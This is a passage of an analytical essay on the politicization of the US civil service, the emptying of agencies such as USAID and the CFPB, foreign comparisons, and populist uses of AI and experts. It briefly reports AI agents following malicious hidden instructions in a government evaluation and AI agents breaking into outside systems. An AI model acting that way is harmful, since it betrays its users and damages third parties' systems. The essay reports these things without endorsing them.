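The complaint also collects statements about motive. J.D. Vance, before he became vice president, said he would advise Trump to fire midlevel officials and "replace them with our people". Russell Vought, now the White House budget director, said in 2024 that he wanted bureaucrats to be "traumatically affected". The plaintiffs chose these remarks to help their case, and OPM's regulation forbids political patronage. But a promise not to fire employees for their politics is hard to enforce if they cannot make anyone outside the agency review why they were fired.

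A dispute over hiring raises similar doubts. OPM added an essay question asking applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports that more than 70,000 job postings included it. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked the question, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. OPM then replaced it and told agencies to ignore answers to the old one.

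### An unwelcome finding

Staff tenure protects the information an agency's head relies on, which protection for the head alone does not. Suppose a government evaluator tests a company's new AI model and finds that it can help an attacker break into a power company's network. The secretary of her department has already praised the model in public, and her division chief would like her to drop the finding.

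With ordinary tenure, the chief can still pressure her, but to dismiss her he must give written reasons, normally 30 days in advance, and let her reply. She can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where the agency must support its reasons with evidence. If he invents a charge of misconduct, he may have to defend it there, and her test results may come out. Under Schedule Policy/Career, he could dismiss her with a short letter, without having to give her a hearing, and her complaint of retaliation would go to a lawyer inside the same department.

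Making the agency's head hard to fire would not protect an evaluator, because the head or the division chief could still dismiss her. An evaluator with tenure can record an accurate warning even when a loyalist runs the agency, although the loyalist can ignore it.

Fear of dismissal can weaken an evaluator's warning even if she keeps her job. Suppose the warning passes through three people before it reaches the agency's head, and each has a 10 percent chance of softening it until it no longer reads as a warning. The chance that it still reads as a warning when it reaches the head is 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If fear of dismissal raises each person's chance of doing this to 40 percent, that probability falls to 22 percent.

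The head then also learns less from good news. If one model in five is dangerous and the tests are perfect, a reassuring report is wrong about 6 percent of the time in the first case and 16 percent in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show why moving only senior managers can matter. The evaluator would probably rank too low for the June list, but the people who pass on her findings might rank high enough.

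In this example, tenure would also protect an evaluator who ran careless tests or exaggerated a danger because she opposed the technology. OPM's supporters could fairly ask who would correct her. Having a second team repeat the test would correct her without giving her superior the power to silence her, but it would take money and time.

### What politicization does to an agency's work

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis compared federal programs using grades that George W. Bush's administration had given them. Programs run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career managers. The appointees had more education and more varied experience on average, but the career managers knew their agencies better and had stayed longer. This is evidence against filling management jobs with loyalists. It is weaker evidence about what happens when career managers keep their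 jobs but become easier to fire.

Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared Brazilian towns where a party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Because the elections were close, the towns were probably similar in other ways. When a new party took over, more school staff were new to their jobs, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Brazil differs from the US case, however, because the new mayors could appoint head teachers, while OPM says it will keep merit hiring.

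Merit hiring may matter more than tenure. *Merit, Tenure, and Bureaucratic Behavior* (2018), by Virginia Oliveros and Christian Schuster, describes an experiment with public employees in the Dominican Republic. It found that examinations and job security both reduced the political services that employees performed for parties, such as campaign work, but only examinations also reduced corruption and increased motivation.

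OPM's best precedent comes from American states. Georgia made new state employees dismissible at will in 1996, and Florida did the same to thousands of managers in 2001. Researchers who studied these reforms did not find a return to wholesale patronage. Neither state, though, presented its reform as a way to defeat a hidden enemy inside the government. If employees believe that a president wants them gone, they may keep quiet or leave before anyone dismisses them.

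### The lawsuits

By late October 2026, neither of two leading lawsuits against the schedule had restored anyone's protection. In Washington, the government asked the court in August to dismiss the Government Accountability Project's case for lack of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs replied on 23 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* shows no ruling on the motion that month. In Maryland, several unions and a group representing environmental employees asked the court in March to let them update their complaint. The Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* lists no decision on the request as of 19 October.

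The form of the June order may make these cases harder to win. OPM wrote its regulation so that the president, rather than OPM, moves each job. The law that lets courts overturn poorly reasoned agency decisions does not apply to the president, because he is not an "agency". The plaintiffs can still challenge the regulation and argue that removing tenure without a hearing violates the Constitution. Bednar thinks they have serious arguments but expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive.

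The administration has a second argument, which would apply to far more than 50,000 jobs. It has fired some career staff on the theory that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss them regardless of statute. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman of New York rejected that theory. Wagner (2026), in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, quotes his warning that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". If higher courts accept the theory, the administration will have little need for the schedule.

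In February 2025, Trump fired a Democratic member of the board that hears employees' appeals and the head of the Office of Special Counsel. The law had shielded both from dismissal at will so that they could judge or investigate the government fairly. Even for employees who keep their appeal rights, job security therefore depends partly on the protection for agency leaders that *Slaughter* weakened.

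### The same story about AI

Critics of AI regulation tell a similar story about people who warn of the technology's dangers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by a Facebook cofounder, was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Many people in the foundation's circle worried about AI catastrophe, and critics saw the funding as an attempt to write that worry into law. The organization that placed the fellows replied that they held varied views and did not lobby. Two months later Politico described another fellowship program that had put AI specialists in Senate offices with money from Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, so outside money was reaching Congress from more than one side of the debate.

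David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, brought the charge to a wider audience in October 2025. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of what AI systems were becoming. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups. He meant capture by industry, in which a company shapes rules to burden its rivals.

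Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that the company preferred a single national standard and had supported a California safety law only because Congress had not acted. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic and excludes almost every startup. Anthropic had also backed the law publicly, so "hidden" poorly describes this part of its lobbying.

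Sacks's charge is easier to test than the deep state story, because one can check which companies bear the costs of a rule. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so it does little to keep competitors out. The charge would be stronger against an AGI authority that issued licenses, because a company that already held one could gain from every delay in licensing a rival. The authority would also probably have to recruit many of its experts from AI companies and safety organizations. Even if those experts' warnings were correct, critics could describe the authority as a lobby with the power to deny licenses.

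## How agencies are closed, emptied or taken over

In 2025 the Trump administration reduced the federal civilian workforce by about a tenth, mostly without new legislation. American University cites personnel data showing that 322,000 people left the government that year and 102,000 joined. Excluding departures of temporary census workers, this was the largest one-year reduction since demobilization after the Second World War, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. Only 24,000 of those who left did so involuntarily. Most of the rest resigned or retired, which staff tenure does not prevent, and many did so after the administration offered months of pay to anyone who would quit.

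The cuts were very uneven. Government Executive (2026) found that every cabinet department shrank, but the Department of Homeland Security lost hardly any staff overall, while the Department of Education lost 69 percent.

### Seven methods

Each method in the table gets around a different protection, so an agency with only one or two protections remains exposed to the other methods.

| Method | Example | Protection it got around | How courts responded |
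| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissing board members | Gwynne Wilcox, National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) | For-cause removal protection | Lower courts reinstated her, and the Supreme Court suspended their orders |
| Denying a quorum | Merit Systems Protection Board | Decisions by a balanced board | Courts can rule on a firing but cannot fill a seat |
| Appointing acting heads | Russell Vought at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Senate confirmation | Judges disqualified several acting prosecutors, but Vought stayed |
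| Stopping payments | Foreign aid | Congress's control of spending | The Supreme Court let stand an order to pay for finished work, but later let the administration withhold about $4 billion |
| Mass layoffs | Many agencies at once | Staff tenure | A California judge barred them in May 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted her order in July |
| Moving functions | Aid programs sent to the State Department | The law that created the agency | A judge objected, but an appeals court suspended his order |
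| Stopping enforcement | CFPB cases against lenders | Duties that Congress assigned | Courts rarely order an agency to bring a case |

Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, reports that five bodies lost their quorums in the first six months of Trump's term, partly because he had fired members. Suppose a nurse loses her job for organizing a union and wins her case before an administrative judge. If the hospital appeals to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) while it lacks a quorum, she has to wait for a final decision until the board has a quorum again. Emptying a board can also be a step toward taking it over. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed two of Trump's nominees to the NLRB, which could then decide cases again with a Republican majority.

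Lewis argues that the president gains even from lawsuits he might lose. If he wins, he gains a new power. If a case drags on, the agency's funding lapses or its staff find other work. If he loses, he can tell supporters that he is fighting a corrupt system. He would have a reason to stop only if he lost support among his own followers.

Congress can still make it harder for an administration to empty an agency. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the administration sent another round of layoff notices, including 1,446 at the Treasury, according to Axios' *These are the federal agencies Trump is targeting for layoffs* (2025). The law that reopened the government in November canceled them. Congress had leverage because the administration needed it to pass a bill, which is seldom the case when the administration empties an agency.

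### USAID: closed without a repeal

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most American foreign aid. It managed more than $40 billion in the 2023 fiscal year and had over 10,000 staff, about two-thirds of them abroad. Congress made it a separate agency by law in 1998, but the president could fire its head at any time.

On 20 January 2025, Trump paused foreign aid for 90 days. In early February, officials closed the headquarters of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became its acting head. The Public's Radio reports that he approved fewer than 300 people as essential staff. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, did most of the work of closing the agency. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding* explains that the team fired people, cut off their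 computer access and took the sign off the building instead of asking Congress to repeal the law establishing the agency.

Rubio canceled 83 percent of USAID's programs in March, and the State Department took over the remainder on 1 July. By the end of the year, the agency had lost 92 percent of its staff, according to American University. A federal judge ruled in March that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Congress had not repealed the 1998 law when the agency stopped work, but later in July it canceled about $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request, which gave the closure some approval after the fact.

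A Lancet study cited by Government Executive (2026) estimated that 14 million people could die by 2030 if the aid cuts continued. The estimate is projected from past links between aid and death rates, and other donors could replace some of the lost funding. Few of the people at risk can vote in the United States, so the harm to them puts little pressure on Congress.

USAID is poor evidence that insulation provokes revolt, because the agency had almost no insulation. Many voters disliked foreign aid, and an essay in Quillette (2025) attributes this largely to exaggerated ideas of its cost. KFF found in 2025 that Americans on average thought foreign aid took up 26 percent of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1 percent. These voters resented the spending, and they could already act on that by electing a president who promised to spend less.

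### The CFPB: emptied despite its own funding

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis and tried to protect it from hostile politicians. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, so it does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. The law also gave its director a five-year term and let the president fire the director only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2020, so the president can now fire the director at will, but it upheld the bureau's funding in 2024.

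Trump fired the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 1 February 2025. A week later Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting head and told staff to stop nearly all work. He also told the Federal Reserve, which funds the bureau, that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already held about $712 million. Independent funding had kept Congress from cutting off the bureau's money, but nothing in the bureau's design required its director to request that money.

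In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 percent of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve, which funds the bureau, had no "earnings" to hand over while it was running at a loss. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this argument in December, and Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, requested $145 million in January 2026.

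Jackson had also barred mass firings in March 2025. The appeals court upheld her order in June 2026, blocking a plan to fire nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In July the bureau and its union agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

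The court orders protected the bureau's jobs more than its work. Its inspector general found that court action had limited the effect of the planned layoffs, but that the orders to stop work had paused 463 examinations and monitoring reviews. He also found that employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave in one two-week pay period in February 2025, the equivalent of 1,447 people drawing salaries without working. His findings appear in the National Law Review's *Inspector General Releases Report on Impact of CFPB Cutbacks*.

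GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's auditors, states that nearly 40 percent of the bureau's staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, all by retirement or voluntary departure. The bureau closed 83 percent of its open examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has started one new case under its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in earlier years.

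Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* adds that this case ended with a $1 fine. Such a small fine can be reasonable because the company was bankrupt and even a token penalty can make its customers eligible for money from a victims' fund. Other decisions helped companies at their customers' expense. The bureau had ordered Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees. It canceled the order in July 2025, and Navy Federal has not paid the refunds.

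The bureau's leaders say they are reducing the burden on companies and staying within the limits of the law. An elected administration is entitled to bring fewer cases. But the bureau did not answer GAO's questions about trends in its supervision, so Congress cannot easily tell a change of priorities from a refusal to do the job. The proposed layoffs would cut the staff from 1,069 to 556.

Losing staff also does damage that may be unintended. FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says* reports that the CFPB left one person to keep track of its data, which include confidential records on banks. The bureau says it had no major breach in the 2026 fiscal year and has fixed many weaknesses.

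### The AI Safety Institute: kept and redirected

In November 2023, the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models and write voluntary guidance. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. The institute had no statute establishing it, its director had no legal protection against being fired, and its first budget was at most $10 million. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

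Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the director of the US AI Safety Institute left a few weeks later. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

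Much of the technical work continued after the name change. Lutnick told the center to test models for dangers that officials can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI said the center had found serious security flaws in one of its products, which the company then fixed. The center has also begun work on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

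The center's new priorities are clearest in its work on foreign models. A September 2025 evaluation found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This was ordinary security testing, but the center also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's claims. Those results may be accurate, but they serve a US government that wants other countries to buy American AI.

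The center is better described as redirected than captured, since it still tests for real flaws. But a cabinet secretary changed its name and mission with a press release, and another could do the same. Its usefulness to the administration seems to have protected it more than any law did. It also places little burden on AI companies, because they take part voluntarily.

### What predicted which agencies were hit

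Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the layoffs of early 2025 with ratings of how liberal or conservative each agency seemed, taken from a survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. The ratings run from −2 for the most liberal to +2 for the most conservative, according to R-bloggers' *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs*. ZME Science reports that agencies rated as more liberal were significantly more likely to face layoffs. Larger agencies were no more likely to face them, and agencies with bigger budgets were only modestly more likely. ZME Science gives no coefficients, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

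Bonica could use expert ratings of agencies that predated the layoffs. Researchers testing other explanations may find no such survey, and experts questioned now already know which agencies were hit. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) proposes asking AI language models instead. The study had models compare pairs of agencies, for example on which was more liberal, and turned the answers into scores. The scores closely matched the older survey and predicted which agencies DOGE targeted.

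The study then used the same method to score how far people see each agency as a "knowledge institution". Agencies with higher scores were more likely to be targeted, even among those with similar ideology scores. This is the closest evidence so far that the administration attacked agencies for their expertise itself. But the agencies it attacked were not necessarily the ones voters resented. The method also works only if the models' training data contained nothing about the layoffs, since otherwise their scores reflect hindsight, as the experts' do.

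Neither analysis isolates the effect of legal independence. The best available comparison is rough. The CFPB, which has its own funding, lost about 39 percent of its staff in eighteen months. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the National Science Foundation, which depend on Congress for money, each lost about 40 percent in roughly a year. The government as a whole lost 10 percent. Independent funding did not spare the CFPB from a loss about four times the average, though without it the bureau might have been closed, as USAID was. A proper test would compare agencies that seem equally liberal but differ in their legal protection, and few such agencies exist.

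Popularity doesn't seem to have protected agencies much from cuts either. In a 2024 Pew survey, 76 percent of Americans viewed the National Park Service favorably, while more people disliked the Internal Revenue Service than liked it. Both lost about a quarter of their staff in the first half of 2025, although the figure for the parks comes from an advocacy group and covers only permanent employees.

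The cuts emptied agencies but, at least at first, did not fill them with loyalists or noticeably change their partisan makeup. In *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, Fenizia and Makridis (2026) found that job satisfaction fell sharply among Democrats and independents and hardly changed among Republicans, but they found no evidence that Democrats were more likely to leave.

### Mexico abolished, Hungary captured

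*The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State* (Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban, 2025) argues that regulators are easy targets because most, unlike courts and central banks, have no visible group of citizens who will defend them. It also points out that populists often keep a regulator and change its purpose. Mexico and Hungary help explain why populists abolish some agencies and repurpose others, because both governments had the votes to abolish any agency they liked.

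In 2023 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and his allies in the Senate left seats empty at INAI, which could order officials to release public records, until it lacked a quorum. The Supreme Court had to let it meet with four members. In February 2024 he proposed closing INAI and several other autonomous bodies that he considered expensive and loyal to business. His party won the June 2024 election by a wide margin. Under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, Congress passed a constitutional amendment that took effect in December and abolished seven bodies, including the regulators of competition, telecommunications and energy. INAI closed in March 2025, and a ministry took over its work.

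After winning two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, created a new media authority with power over broadcasting licenses and fines. Orbán appointed its first president for nine years, and Fidesz's majority chose every member of the council she chaired. Long terms usually protect experts from politicians, but here they let the party's appointees keep their posts even if it lost the next election. In 2021 Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, lost its Budapest frequency after the council refused to renew its license.

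One difference is how useful each body was to those in power. A licensing authority can reward friendly broadcasters and punish hostile ones. INAI mostly embarrassed the government, so controlling it would have been little more useful than closing it. Treaties also mattered. EU law requires independent regulators in several fields, and it is easier to prove that a government has abolished a regulator than that it has filled one with friends. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada has rules on competition and telecommunications authorities, and Mexico created new bodies with some technical independence in those two fields. It created no such replacement for INAI.

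A party that expects to lose an election has a further reason to capture an agency rather than abolish it, because its appointees may stay in office after it loses. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the chair of the broadcasting council, whom it had helped install for a six-year term, stayed on. He held back license-fee money from public television under the new government.

The American cases fit reasonably well with the idea that leaders keep agencies whose powers they can use and close the others, though two or three countries cannot establish a rule. Trump kept the FTC, which can investigate companies, and the AI center, which can test Chinese models. He closed USAID, whose grants he did not want to make. The CFPB fits less well, since a president could use its powers against banks he disliked. Perhaps he had other ways to act against them, or valued the bureau's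 inactivity more.

### How voters responded

During DOGE's early months, Morning Consult found that more voters were open to cutting agencies' funds than to closing the agencies, including the Department of Education and the National Institutes of Health. Most voters also did not agree that the civil service leans left. In a Pew survey in April 2025, 55 percent disapproved of the administration's cuts to federal agencies and 44 percent approved. The approval came mostly from Trump's own party, so he had little reason to fear losing his supporters, which Lewis thinks would stop him.

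Election results are harder to interpret, because they are consistent with voters punishing the president's party for the cuts but do not show that they did. Democrats won Virginia's governorship by about 15 points in November 2025, in a state with many federal workers, but the president's party has lost all but one election for governor there since 1977. A year later, Democrats took both houses of Congress, according to Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026). A president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters were also thinking about prices, immigration and Trump himself.

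Voters elsewhere objected later or not at all. Sheinbaum's approval stayed above 70 percent in the months after Mexico's regulators closed. Fidesz won the three elections that followed its media law, helped by changes to the electoral rules and by the friendly media the law encouraged.

Voters who want an agency back may have to wait for a new president. Ballard Spahr, a law firm, thinks the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could regain its former stature from January 2029, when the next president takes office. Until then, a Democratic Congress can hold hearings and refuse to confirm a director, but it cannot appoint one. By 2029, many of the examiners who left will have spent years in other jobs. Private lawyers are meanwhile learning to bring the cases the CFPB has dropped.

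## Populist leaders who embrace experts and AI

In 2025 the Trump administration emptied agencies of staff, but it also recruited software engineers and gave them AI tools for choosing which contracts and regulations to cancel. A year later it set up a task force on AI and asked the president's science advisers to study the risks. A populist government can evidently want expertise and still attack expert agencies, and which experts it keeps may depend on whether they can refuse its leader.

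### What populism and technocracy share

Daniele Caramani, a political scientist, argues in *Will vs. Reason* (2017) that populism and technocracy are both criticisms of party government. Parties assume that a society contains groups with conflicting interests, and that their representatives make policy by bargaining. Populists and technocrats both believe instead that society has one common interest. Populists think a leader who voices the people's will can identify it, and technocrats think an expert who reasons from evidence can.

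Suppose two towns both want the region's only new hospital. Party politicians might give one town the hospital and the other a new road. A technocrat would calculate which site saves more lives, while a populist would declare that ordinary people have always wanted the hospital in the second town. Neither would see much value in the compromise, or in continued objections from the losing town. Caramani adds that both views allow little accountability, since they rely on citizens trusting whoever has found the right answer.

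In *Technopopulism* (2021), Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti describe politicians who combine populism with appeals to expertise. A technopopulist claims to speak for the whole people and to have the technical competence to solve their problems, and bypasses parties and established agencies. In their account, this style spread as parties lost their ties to unions, churches and social classes. Examples include Emmanuel Macron's movement in France and Italy's Five Star Movement, which promised to pool the knowledge of ordinary citizens online.

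### Andrej Babiš and the state as a firm

Andrej Babiš, who made his fortune in farming, food and chemicals, founded the Czech party ANO in 2011 and promised to run the state as a firm. He became finance minister in 2014 and prime minister in 2017. In *The State as a Firm* (2019), Lenka Buštíková and Petra Guasti call his approach technocratic populism, because he bypassed the parties to appeal directly to ordinary people and offered them competent management instead of an ideology.

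As Czech finance minister, Andrej Babiš made restaurants, and later shops, report each cash sale to the tax office over the internet. Many small businesses hated the system, but it was a technical answer to the real problem of unreported income. In a 2017 book he proposed abolishing the Senate and cutting the lower house from 200 members to 101. A manager who thinks debate wastes time might well want this, but it would also have left fewer legislators able to block him.

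Babiš overruled his health ministry during the pandemic, much as the owner of a firm can overrule its engineers. In August 2020 the ministry announced that masks would return to many indoor places in September, but Babiš objected, and within days it dropped most of the plan. Infections climbed, the health minister resigned, and Babiš admitted that he had made a mistake and appointed an epidemiologist as the new minister. Infections rose across Europe that autumn, so nobody can say how many cases his decision caused. But the ministry's experts had no way to keep their plan in place once the prime minister disagreed.

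### Putting AI to work

DOGE, the cost-cutting team, applied the same style using AI. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution* (2025) describes junior staff using AI, perhaps without supervision, to search large federal datasets for waste and suggest changes to regulation. Journalists later documented two of the tools in detail.

In 2025 ProPublica obtained the code of a tool that Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer, had written to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool gave an AI model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and instructed it to label unnecessary contracts "munchable". The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one for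 maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Lavingia said he would never recommend simply following his code's output. Staff were supposed to review the list, so the model may not have made the decisions alone.

The Washington Post reported on a second tool, which DOGE hoped would help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules. According to a DOGE presentation, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A lawyer would need about three months to check them at half an hour per section. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had wrongly flagged some of the regulations as based on a misreading of the law.

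In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. The government did not explain who would check Diella's decisions on tenders, and officials continued to award them in the first months after the appointment. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the "minister", so he legally held any power it had.

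Later events made the promise harder to believe. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for the head and deputy head of the state agency that had built Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders. Early in 2026 the actress whose face and voice the government had used for Diella went to court over their use. Rama leads an established party and wants Albania to join the European Union, so many scholars would not call him a populist. The case is better evidence of how a leader can present his own authority as the neutral judgment of a machine than of how populists embrace AI.

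The US government chatbot America.gov was a test of how much a leader will tolerate from such a tool. Trump launched it on 29 September 2026 to answer questions from official sources, using technology from Google and xAI, according to TheWrap's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*. Its answers contradicted him on the 2020 election. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that the site began to decline "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump* says it was unclear whether officials had changed its settings, and the next day the chatbot still contradicted his claim about record inflation. If officials did restrict its answers, they did not have to give written reasons or face an appeal, as they would have with a tenured employee.

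### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), but a series of break-ins to outside systems by AI agents made those fears harder to dismiss. His administration had already begun to rebuild some of what it had cut. When Trump signed an order on AI in June 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator quoted by Newsday, welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

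On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
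3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Each company picks its own auditor and can usually switch to another.

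Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, now an outside adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Months earlier, the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato had argued in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that large technology firms and populist leaders both treat regulators and courts as obstacles, though for different reasons. The accord fits that argument because it gives no regulator a role, but Amodei's reservation suggests that not every company wanted to stop at the accord.

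On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was previously a Wall Street lawyer and head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Scott Kupor, whose personnel office wrote the rule that removes job protection from career staff. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

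The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Within 120 days, it must give them a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Its charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays Politico's account of the charter, the Force will last 120 days unless Wiles extends it or moves its functions to another agency.

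The deadline runs from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. At that first meeting, members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess cyber, biological and model-control risks, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* adds that Sacks will lead a risk study. He had already praised the accord but had also backed the idea of a slowdown, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The members also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

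The Justice Department set up a matching task force in a 13 October memo. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. This could prevent duplicated work, but it also gives political appointees a chance to intervene in cases against companies the president likes or dislikes.

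By early December the administration had published accounts of meetings and deadlines, but not yet the main report. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by then.

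The Force can draw on scientists, intelligence officials and the Pentagon's engineers, but it is not insulated from the president. He can dismiss every official who leads it, including Ferguson, who lost his legal protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The people who receive the science council's findings can ignore them, even when they are alarming.

### Experts who can refuse

These cases suggest that a leader who claims to know the people's will can use experts who only advise him, because he can take credit for good advice and drop the rest. Experts who can block a decision, or publish against his wishes without losing their jobs, threaten that claim, so he will probably attack them and keep the advisers.

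| Leader | Experts | Power to refuse | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rafael Correa, Ecuador | Planning secretariat | Little | He expanded its role |
| Rafael Correa, Ecuador | Central bank | Considerable | The 2008 constitution gave monetary policy to the executive |
| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | Scientists measuring deforestation | They could publish, but the government could fire their director | The director lost his post in 2019 after defending the data |
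| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | Central bank | Considerable | He signed a 2021 law giving its leaders fixed terms |
| Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico | Central bank | Considerable | He left it independent while it raised interest rates to 11.25 percent |
| Andrej Babiš, Czech Republic | Central bank | Considerable | It kept its independence and raised rates sharply days before the election he lost in 2021 |

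Correa, an economist, fits the mechanism well, but the other three central bank cases do not. López Obrador tried to close several autonomous bodies but left the Bank of Mexico alone, perhaps because investors would have punished an attack on it immediately. Babiš may have lacked the power to weaken the Czech central bank, since the constitution protects it and he led only a minority government.

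Bolsonaro is harder to explain because he gave the central bank more protection. His law let the bank's governor, whom he had appointed, stay until the end of 2024, two years into the next presidential term. This resembles the insurance motive that Gratton and Edenhofer describe, but the bank also restrained Bolsonaro, raising its main interest rate from 2 percent to 13.75 percent before the 2022 election.

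Experts without power are also at risk. Leaders fired or overruled the Brazilian scientists and the Czech health ministry once their advice became unwelcome. The mechanism therefore has to be stated more narrowly: leaders prefer experts they can override, and tolerate other experts when attacking them would hurt the leaders more than obeying them. A few selected cases can suggest this rule, but they don't show how often it holds.

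### The defense of elected control

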